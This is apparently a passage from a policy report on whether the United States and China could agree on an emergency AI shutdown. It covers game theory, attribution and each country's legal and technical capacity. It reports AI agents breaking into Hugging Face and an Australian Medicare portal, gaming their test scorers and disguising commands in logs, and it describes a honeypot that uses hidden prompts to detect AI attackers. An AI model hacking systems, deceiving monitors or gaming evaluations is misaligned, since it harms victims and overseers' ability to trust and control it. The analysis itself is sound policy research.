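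RAND's study doesn't specify values, so these numbers are invented. Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so that accelerating alone is worth an extra 12 before the shared loss. Two cautious countries each expect 70. If the shared loss is 5, a country that accelerates alone expects 77, so both accelerate. If the shared loss is 20, a country that accelerates alone expects only 62, so it has no reason to do so. But if it thinks its rival will accelerate, it still does better by accelerating too, with an expected 50 instead of 38.

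That last result depends on the assumption that once one country accelerates, both face the full danger, so a second reckless programme adds none. In reality, two would probably be more dangerous than one, and a country might then hold back even if its rival didn't. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would alter the game.

In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose between caution and acceleration in each round until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, cautious development yields high returns in the meantime, the first-mover advantage is modest and the shared harm is large. Each country can also deter the other from cheating by threatening to respond with permanent acceleration.

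Threats of later punishment would probably deter cheating less in an emergency. A government that must answer within hours may not expect another round, although cheating could still damage the rest of the relationship. Repetition may not help much anyway. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a one-off game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth. Adding repeated play, powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes the competition worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time.

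Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries can cooperate only if they agree that the risks of acceleration outweigh the advantage of being first, and have ways to share information and check what the other is doing. This is a reasonable reading of their model, but the model assumes that both countries have the same information, see the same risks and face the same payoffs, which leaves out some of the hardest parts of a crisis.

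In both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, the two governments choose at the same moment, but in a real shutdown one might go first. In an assurance game, going first would help because the other government would no longer have to guess whether its rival would stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would give the other government the advantage it wanted, which is to continue while its rival stops.

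### Does the risk of extinction remove the dilemma?

If an AI might kill everyone, there seems to be little point in cheating, because the winner would die too. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this argument about building superintelligence. Suppose one country pauses and the other considers going ahead. The second country wins if its AI is safe, and everyone loses if it isn't. If the disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a joint pause is more attractive when the chance of disaster is above 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, because the other country is already pausing.

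Other models support this point. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is intermediate, both racing and restraint are possible, and when it is high, mutual racing is no longer stable.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that choose between a moratorium on superintelligence and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In one case, the states are equally matched, the winner takes all, and there is little doubt about what it takes to win. The formulas then imply that a state will race even if its rival pauses, unless it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it thinks a catastrophe would be between 1.6 and about 8.9 times as bad, it pauses only if it expects its rival to pause.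 Above 8.9, it pauses whatever its rival does.

In an uneven race, the two countries become willing to pause at different levels of severity. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both countries chose the same policy, it is willing to pause alone once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The country behind keeps racing until a catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad, because it sees the leader's pause as a chance to catch up. Between those values, the leader pauses even though it knows its rival won't.

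A large shared risk can remove the prisoner's dilemma, but it often leaves an assurance game in which both governments may still refuse. How serious that is depends on how much a government would lose by holding back while the other races. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates its case for cooperation with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The paper is right that agreements don't need perfect trust, and that the trust needed falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable. But its payoffs make holding back alone only slightly worse than a mutual race, and a government that had just cut off its own banks and data centres might lose far more.

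The same test can be applied to the shutdown formula. Raising L from 100 to 1,000 to represent a threat to national survival, with everything else unchanged, lowers the trust needed from 0.60 to about 0.09. The extinction argument is therefore strong if there is agreement on the other numbers.

It is weaker if a government also sees acting alone as a threat to its survival. If officials fear that their rival would use the shutdown to gain permanent dominance, and so raise D to 500, the trust needed goes back up to 0.64. In Katzke and Futerman's example of this reasoning, the United States thinks that developing superintelligence carries a 10% risk of human extinction. It also sees a 20% chance that China will develop it if America doesn't, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If American leaders consider both outcomes as bad as extinction, they accept the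 10% risk. Chinese leaders could reason the same way about the United States.

The two governments may also disagree about q, the chance that the danger is real. Even with L at 1,000, a government refuses to join a partner it fully trusts if it puts that chance below 2%. Officials could easily be that doubtful if they thought a rival had invented the emergency. Barnett expects disagreement about risk even when a dangerous model is known to exist. In a crisis, the two governments might not even agree on what the model was doing, and evidence would reach them at different times and from sources they trust to different degrees.

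There is some evidence that governments now take the danger more seriously. Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since November 2023. But most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Abiri notes that President Trump has since dismissed AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership". The break-in at Hugging Face may have shifted opinion again.

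Domestic politics could also make leaders less willing to act than these models imply. Roussel and colleagues point out that America's four-year election cycle can favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest. A president would have to answer immediately for closed banks and cancelled operations, and might never be able to prove that the shutdown had prevented something worse. Chinese leaders face no competitive election, but they would also struggle to explain the damage to people who had seen no sign of danger.

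Two governments that agree about the danger might still refuse to join if neither knows that the other agrees. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty about an adversary's aims or capabilities from uncertainty about what the adversary believes. In the first example, with L at 100, suppose that Washington and Beijing both put q at 0.6, but each thinks there is an even chance that the other puts it at only 0.3 and will refuse. Each can then be at most 50% confident that the other will join, and needs to be more than 60% confident to join itself. Both refuse, although each would have joined if it had known what the other thought. Convincing each government separately that the danger is real would not be enough, because each would also have to know that the other was convinced.

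## Can a government tell an accident from an attack or a trick?

A government that receives a warning about a rogue AI has to work out whether the incident is happening as described, where the AI came from, whether anyone is directing it, and whether the proposed remedy serves some other purpose. In the first hours, much of its evidence may come from the rival that is asking for help.

A victim can often confirm an intrusion from its own logs, but the best evidence of where the AI came from and what its operators told it to do is usually in the logs of whoever ran it. Officials can judge a requested remedy by comparing it with the evidence. If Washington asks Beijing to shut down eight data centres but can show traces of the AI in only three, Chinese officials will want to know why the other five are on the list, especially if Chinese companies train their best models there.

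Two incidents in 2026 show how long it can take to establish even the basic facts. In both, OpenAI's agents broke into someone else's computers while working on tasks the company had set them.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June (18 June in the United States) |
| Victim notices | By 16 July | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI knows its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
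| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from break-in to notification | 9 days | 83 days |

### How two companies traced the Hugging Face attack

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into the company's servers. The company had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days, so it knew much of what the attacker had done. But it did not know which model the agents ran on, or even whether the model was commercial or open-weight.

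The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems on 19 July. A day later, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies realised only then they were probably investigating the same incident.

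Each company had half of the evidence, and they found the match because they were willing to compare what they had. Rival governments would have to do the same, which would show each government what the other could see on its networks.

An investigator who traced the traffic one step back from the victim could easily have blamed an innocent company. The agents logged in with other people's credentials and sent requests through a cloud application and a website screenshot service that belonged to outsiders. They used a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site to pass commands to the machines they had taken over.

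It took longer to find out why the agents had attacked. OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some acted as recruiters. To an outsider, this could have looked like a human-run operation with a commander and staff.

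Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' recorded reasoning, which Hugging Face could not. Many agents had impossible test tasks and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. Hugging Face had concluded from about 17,600 recovered actions that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The researchers found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The difference matters little here, but it would matter a great deal if the agents had been reading a defence ministry's files and the ministry had to work out why.

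Even the operator's logs may be partly false. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones. All the falsification the researchers found was small, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. A more capable AI trying to avoid a shutdown would have reason to deceive people as well.

The investigation also had limits that a rival government would notice. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the researchers said they had disclosed any important redactions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They published on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. METR, the research group where two of the researchers work, has acknowledged that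 a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Can research make agents easier to trace?

In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed attaching an ID to each running copy of an AI system, so that anyone who dealt with it could look up information such as who was responsible for it. This could work well for agents that book flights or negotiate purchases, because their operators want other people to trust them. It is much less useful against an agent that removes its ID or uses a stolen one, and the Hugging Face attackers relied heavily on stolen credentials.

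Another approach is to recognise an AI by its behaviour. Also in 2024, Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, set up a decoy server that fed hidden instructions to its attackers and timed their replies. A language model will probably follow the instructions and answer within seconds, whereas an ordinary attack program ignores them and a human takes longer. In about three months, the server recorded more than eight million attack attempts and identified eight possible AI agents. The method can suggest that an attacker is an AI, but it can't show who runs it.

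Identifying the model would narrow the search for its operator if only one company could run it, but would help very little if the model were open-weight. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for its own investigation because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked its requests. If the attackers had also used GLM-5.2, a hurried official might have blamed China for an attack launched from an American laboratory.

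The names agents use are even weaker evidence of who is behind them. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agents had taken over a German programmers' wiki and posted more than 10,000 messages on it. *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reported that the agents used labels such as "OAI researcher No. 26". The labels turned out to be a good clue, but anyone who wanted to frame OpenAI could have used them too. China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, warned in its account of the incident that such meeting points for agents cross borders and are hard to trace.

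The best evidence in 2026 came from ordinary investigation with access to the systems at both the source and the target of the attack. No published method can reliably trace an uncooperative AI agent to its operator within a few hours, let alone prove that the operator didn't intend the attack.

### The Medicare delay

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

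For almost eight weeks, no one appears to have known about the breach. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It told Australia 29 days later, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. No one noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and staff confirmed only on 15 September that the portal had a security flaw. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

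At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as also explaining that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts. Both explanations are consistent with good faith, but a rival government would struggle to believe them.

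Suppose the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry. In September, Beijing would have received an American message admitting that an American AI had entered its systems in June and calling it an accident. An intelligence service whose operation was about to be exposed would send much the same message. Chinese officials would also ask what had happened in the 29 days when the company knew and they did not.

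In some ways, these cases make the problem look worse than it would be in a crisis. The damage was small, so no one had to hurry. Both governments would probably notice failing hospitals much sooner than a few stolen statistics. OpenAI knew whose agent it was as soon as it found the Medicare breach, so most of the delay had nothing to do with tracing it. Reporting has also improved. OpenAI told New South Wales about a later break-in within 48 hours.

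In other ways, the cases are too encouraging. OpenAI still had the agents' logs, did not want the attack to continue and could switch the agents off. If agents were running on stolen weights in rented data centres, there might be no helpful company to ask. Hugging Face and OpenAI were also in the same country and already did business together, while Australia is an American ally. Even 48 hours is too long if a government needs an answer the same day.

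Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". That is good advice for a company warning an ally. It probably also holds between rivals when the warning includes no request, since the other side can easily check its own networks. A request to shut down data centres needs much stronger proof, but gathering that proof gives the AI more time to spread.

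### Why the warning side may withhold proof

The most convincing evidence is often the most dangerous to share, because complete logs of an AI's attack would include instructions for repeating it. The agents in the Hugging Face case exploited several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a widely available program that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. OpenAI could report these flaws to the program's developer and help test the fixes. If Washington sent the logs to Beijing before the fixes were ready, it would give a rival working methods for breaking into American companies. The logs would also contain any passwords the agents had stolen.

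To show what a rogue AI can do, a government might have to let the other side examine the model. Sharing the model's weights would give away one of the most valuable things an AI company owns. Even transcripts carry some risk, because a competitor can train its own model on them. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but American officials seem very unlikely to approve giving the same material to Beijing.

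Intelligence agencies have a similar problem. If American spies discovered a runaway Chinese model by secretly breaking into a Chinese laboratory, sharing the evidence could show Beijing how they got in. Washington might therefore share only its conclusion, which Beijing would have good reason to doubt. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the durability of the planned US-China incident channel would depend on how it protects sensitive information.

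The evidence may also embarrass the sender. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signals. An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet around 26 May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to a test of the agents' hacking skills, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed Artifactory in early July, OpenAI repaired some of the flaws and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before agents got out again. A government that had ignored similar signals would be tempted to send a shorter and more flattering account. If the other side later found the gaps, it might also doubt the parts that were true.

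### Why the receiving side may suspect exaggeration

A government that sends a warning may also want to slow its rival's research, gain access to the rival's data centres or shift blame for its own mistake. It may also exaggerate without meaning to, because officials who fear the worst tend to report the worst case. The receiving government should therefore weigh evidence by how hard it would be to produce if the warning were false.

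The shutdown formula shows how much this matters. Suppose Chinese officials put q, the chance that the danger is real, at 0.3, and Washington sends them logs that a real incident would produce nine times in ten. If a false alarm or a trick could produce equally convincing logs half the time, the officials should raise q only to 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.44. If it could do so only one time in ten, q rises to about 0.79. With the other values from the first example, the trust Beijing needs in Washington falls from 0.86 to 0.72 when q is 0.44, and to 0.50 when q is 0.79.

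AI makes convincing fakes easier to produce. After the Hugging Face attack, Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, called for reports to separate confirmed facts from speculation and from claims that still lack evidence. One reason he gave was that people can now easily generate technical analyses with AI, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. Evidence that a government can find on its own machines is much harder to fake, so a list of places to look might persuade Beijing more than a long report from an American agency.

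Some evidence suggests that Chinese institutions can accept that an American AI incident was an accident. ChinaTalk quotes a newspaper of China's science ministry as reporting that no human had directly told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and state-led social media accounts promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model". The Ministry of State Security also described the agents as out of control in its account of the German wiki, though it criticised the companies for slow disclosure. But the victims were American and German, so Beijing had nothing to lose by believing OpenAI. It might have read the same evidence differently if the agents had entered a Chinese power company.

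### How existing accusations would colour a warning

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models to attack about thirty organisations, and that AI had carried out most of the operation. China's foreign ministry replied that China opposes hacking and acts against it. An American official who remembered that report would be slow to believe that a new wave of AI agents from Chinese servers was an accident, even if it was.

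China also accuses the United States of hacking. In October 2025, its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of a long hacking campaign against the centre that keeps China's standard time, on which communications, finance and power systems rely. The US embassy did not directly address the charge and called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. A Chinese official who believed the accusation would hesitate to give American investigators access to a Chinese network, whatever emergency they described.

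The dispute over copying is more directly relevant to a request to shut down AI. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of industrial-scale *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They said the developers did this "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The accused companies include Z.ai, whose model Hugging Face had used two months earlier to investigate OpenAI's agents.

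China's Commerce Ministry called the charge baseless and said distillation was a common practice that American companies also used. It accused Washington of trying to suppress competition and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused Washington of using its security agencies to serve private commercial interests. In a crisis, those same agencies might well have to vouch for a warning about a rogue AI. If they then asked Beijing to disable Chinese open-weight models, Chinese officials would already have another explanation for the request, which is that it served American companies.

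The ministry also said that China was willing to discuss AI between governments, and by November the two countries were setting up their warning channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. The two governments kept talking despite the accusations, but the accusations do make a denial less informative. A day after the American charge, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington not to make unfounded accusations, while saying she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). If Beijing denied directing a rogue AI, American officials would expect the same words whether or not they were true. Chinese officials would have just as little reason to rely on an American denial, so either government would have to support a true denial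 with evidence, quite possibly from logs it would rather keep secret.

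## How do the two countries' technology situations affect what each would accept?

The same request can burden one country much more than the other. Switching off the most capable AI models would mostly hurt American companies, while disabling open-weight models would mostly hurt Chinese ones. China's government can quickly disconnect the country from foreign networks, but the US government has no system for doing the same. The table shows where each country stood on five points in 2026.

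| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations since at least 2025 | Largest training runs about 2 × 10²⁵ operations (October) |
| Compute and chips | Companies can buy Nvidia's newest chips | Huawei's chips about two generations behind (July); Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the best chip available under licence (November) |
| Open-weight models | Leading models mostly closed; one company withdrew two of them within hours (June) | Most leading developers publish weights (October) |
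| Economic stake in AI | OpenAI alone valued at nearly $800 billion (May) | Leading listed AI companies valued at about $20 billion each (May); core "smart economy" industries worth at least 1 trillion yuan, or roughly $140 billion (July) |
| State control | Government review of new models voluntary (May) | Companies must register before exporting any of 23 AI technologies (from 16 October) |

### The capability gap

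Treasury Secretary Bessent has said that China is "trailing substantially", in a clip played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. Estimates of training compute support his claim. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Epoch had estimated about 25 times as many for Grok 4, an American model released in July 2025. But this measure makes Chinese models look weaker than they are, because many of them use only a small part of the network for each task and so need fewer operations.

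A government that is behind might welcome a halt, depending on how it ends. Suppose China is six months behind. If both countries stop for two weeks, it is still six months behind when they restart, and Beijing has lost little. If only the most capable models stop, China gains two weeks. But if the halt lasts until someone proves that stronger models are safe, the gap could become permanent. Chinese officials would therefore want to know who could end the halt before agreeing to it.

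Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a technology as "a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The same article describes a similar American fear, based on talks on trade and cybersecurity in which Beijing presented itself as the weaker side and won terms that Washington later regretted. American officials might therefore see a Chinese request for easier conditions in a shutdown as the same tactic, even if China really did have less computing power to spare.

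The leading country also has reasons both for and against cooperating. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve AI talks, according to The Straits Times. That confidence may not make him willing to accept a shutdown that puts the lead at risk. But a serious accident is more likely to come from the country with the most capable agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were American, and Washington might need Chinese help to contain a future incident caused by American agents.

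The wording of a request could determine which country it burdens more. An agreement to stop every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have applied to no Chinese model released as of 20 October 2026. A limit of two trillion parameters would have applied to four, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. American companies rarely publish the size of their models, so Beijing couldn't easily tell which American models the parameter limit covered.

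### Chips and export controls

China's best models depend on hardware that the United States can influence. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that July, where Chinese engineers told Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading ones. Chinese companies therefore still do most of their frontier training on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad.

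Any request to shut down data centres in third countries would be especially sensitive for China. The Straits Times reported that the US Commerce Department's November restrictions also covered overseas centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. If those centres were shut down in an emergency, Washington could press the host governments to keep them off afterwards. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the shutdown would cut off the computing power that the export controls had already begun to restrict.

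More chips made in China would ease this fear. Huawei's Atlas 950 system, due in full at the end of 2026, links up to 8,192 chips so that they work like one large computer. Chinese companies that trained AI on such systems would depend less on American goodwill to restart after a shutdown. But if a rogue AI got into these systems, only Beijing could switch them off.

Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the export controls make AI less safe, because developers who are short of chips devote less computing power to testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because safety testing uses machines that could otherwise serve paying customers. Graylin thinks the controls do hurt Chinese companies, but that the companies have built workarounds into their normal operations, so further tightening would achieve less and damage trust more. His contacts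 said they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

### Open-weight models and the promise to switch off

If Washington promised to switch off a closed American model, it could keep the promise by ordering one company to act, as it did with Anthropic in June. Beijing couldn't do the same for a Chinese open-weight model. It could close the developer's service and order Chinese data centres to delete their copies, but copies abroad would keep running. Some would be in the United States, where Amazon's cloud service offers models from the Chinese company Z.ai. American officials who saw the model still running might accuse Beijing of cheating, even if the copies they saw were on computers in the United States.

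The size of the best models helps investigators a little, because they could concentrate on data centres and ignore laptops. The largest models are about one terabyte, which only just fits in the memory of a server with eight H200 chips, so anyone running one needs at least one such server and in practice probably two. But smaller open-weight models run on much cheaper machines and might be good enough to keep an attack going.

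A government can more credibly promise to stop every copy of a model it finds on its own territory than to switch off the model. The first promise is less reassuring, but both sides could keep it.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring licences to export the weights and other core technology of large AI models. The draft covers models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Reports differ on whether a model must also have been trained on sensitive Chinese data.

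Registration became compulsory immediately, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), which cites a social media account linked to state television. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November.

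China's commerce ministry said the proposed AI export controls would keep AI under human control and keep dangerous tools, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious code, away from "non-state actors or malicious entities" (Global Times, *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). According to the statement, the rules would exempt anything already public and offer automatic licences for open-source work. They could therefore give Beijing a record of new releases and a chance to stop a dangerous one, but Beijing can't use them to recall a model after its release. The rules might also speed up some releases, since companies have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

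Helping to disable their own models would also make Chinese companies less attractive to foreign customers, who like open weights partly because no government can take them away. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng urges the government to win foreign users for Chinese AI with a "land-grabbing" mentality, at a loss if necessary. Beijing would undo some of that work if it helped to switch off models that foreign companies relied on. But the customers would bear most of the immediate damage, which might make it easier for Beijing to agree.

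### Economic dependence

American investors have far more money at stake in AI companies than Chinese investors do. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* put OpenAI's value at nearly $800 billion in May 2026, and that of leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. A halt of uncertain length could lower American share prices within hours, hurting pension funds and the president's approval ratings. However, these valuations reflect what investors expect to earn and are little help in predicting what would stop working during a halt.

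China is deliberately increasing its reliance on AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The figure Xi gave in July for core smart-economy industries, 1 trillion yuan, is still small beside annual national output of about 140 trillion yuan. A pause in AI services would therefore probably harm China less in 2026 than in 2030, when factories and local governments may have lost the ability to work without them.

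Cutting international connections would hurt Chinese AI companies sooner than American ones. Text-based AI services earn little inside China, according to Graylin, and a growing share of the Chinese companies' revenue comes from abroad.

Dependence on technology can give a government reason to accept a shutdown as well as reason to refuse one. A country that runs its hospitals through a few cloud providers would lose a great deal by switching those providers off, and perhaps more if a rogue AI took them over. It would have good reason to accept a short, planned outage while engineers could still control the restart, but good reason to refuse if the AI was elsewhere and the outage was the only damage it could see.

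### China's network border

For decades, almost all of China's international internet traffic passed through gateways in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. The government has since approved a few more, and state-owned carriers run them. The filtering system that foreigners call the Great Firewall inspects the traffic. It gives false answers to requests for banned website names, discards data going to banned addresses, and sends forged messages that make both computers end a connection.

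China's national internet filter can affect nearly everyone's connections at once. On 20 August 2025, it broke most encrypted web connections between China and the rest of the world for about 74 minutes. Outside researchers couldn't tell whether this was a test or a mistake. The United States has no national filter, and private companies own most of the cables and landing stations that connect it to other countries.

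China has also kept a whole region offline for months. After deadly riots in Ürümqi in July 2009, the authorities cut off internet access across Xinjiang, a region of about 20 million people, and blocked text messages and international calls. They restored services in stages and allowed full access on 14 May 2010, about ten months later. Until then, residents could open a limited set of local websites, and some businesspeople travelled to neighbouring Gansu province to read their email.

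The shutdown in Xinjiang showed that the Chinese state can impose a very long shutdown and is prepared to accept the economic damage. It is weaker evidence about a shutdown of Shanghai, because Xinjiang produced only a little over 1% of China's output at the time. The authorities were also trying to stop people from communicating, not to contain an AI, and they succeeded while the region's computers and local network stayed on. A rogue AI on a server in Ürümqi could still have moved between local machines.

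Closing the national border would leave the same gap on a much larger scale. It could keep out an AI that was entirely abroad, and it would cut agents inside China off from foreign servers that store their files or send them instructions. But agents that have their own weights and can plan for themselves don't need those servers. Chinese engineers would also lose access to foreign security updates and to colleagues abroad who were fighting the same system.

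The border therefore makes China better able to help, because China can carry out a request to isolate itself. But it also makes refusal more tempting. Chinese officials who believe they can keep the AI out may see little reason to close data centres at home, and they might find out too late that the AI was already inside.

### Who can order a shutdown?

No American official has a clear legal power to switch off the internet. The closest is Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which allows the president to close radio stations, which might include mobile networks, once he proclaims a national emergency. To close wired networks, which carry most internet traffic, he must proclaim "a state or threat of war" involving the United States. No president has used this power against the internet, and companies would probably challenge its use in court as a violation of free speech.

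The wartime condition could make a crisis worse. A president who wanted to use the law against a rogue AI would first have to announce a threat of war. Beijing might hear that announcement before seeing any proof that the danger came from an AI.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block Americans from doing business with foreign persons in response to a threat from abroad. That could stop an American cloud company from renting servers to a foreign customer, but the law fits poorly when an American company's AI agent has escaped within the United States. In practice, the president would probably start by asking companies to shut down machines. Most would cooperate if hospitals were failing and they could see that the AI was on their machines, but they would be much less willing to shut down clean machines at a foreign government's request.

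China faces lower legal obstacles to a network shutdown than the United States does. Its Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities temporarily restrict network communications in particular regions to deal with a major security incident, if the State Council decides on or approves the measure. A nationwide shutdown would stretch the meaning of "particular regions", but a Chinese court seems very unlikely to stop one.

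The Chinese government also has a strong hold over AI companies. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin. ChinaTalk describes how a Chinese security review led to the reversal of Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus, even though Manus had moved to Singapore.

Beijing would mainly struggle to get accurate information quickly. Local leaders control much of the practical support for AI companies, and Graylin reports that their superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. These targets give officials reasons to describe an escaped agent as a minor technical fault, or to spare their city's biggest data centre. Chinese orders also have little effect on machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

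Each government could easily overestimate what the other can do. American officials may assume that a Chinese leader who does not shut something down has chosen not to. Chinese officials who remember the June order against Anthropic may not believe a US president who says he needs a court order.

### Does China see the same danger?

American specialists often say that Chinese experts see AI mainly as a source of growth. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the United States is focused on AGI and China on spreading AI through its economy. Sullivan said that Chinese officials had found loss of control "a bit abstract", and American delegates came away from talks in Geneva in 2024 with the same impression. There is Chinese evidence for this view in the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism*,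 which describes advisers who call AI a new "engine" of growth. Even the sceptics it covers worry mostly about hype, poor coordination and jobs, though some also raise safety.

Chinese policy texts put growth first but also treat loss of control as a real risk. The government's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by calling AI "an important driving force" for industrial change. Two months later, version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework added the prevention of loss of control to its guiding principles.

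China's clearest statement came from Xi (2026), whose speech to the Shanghai conference on 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, called for early warning and emergency response systems and for measures "to forestall loss of control". OpenAI had not yet discovered that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, so the speech was not a reaction to that news.

It is less clear what Xi meant. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, says the speech contained his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she adds that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She does not think the speech proves that China's leaders worry about AI systems pursuing goals of their own.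 Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a shift that began as Chinese models approached the frontier, but leaves open whether it will lead to action.

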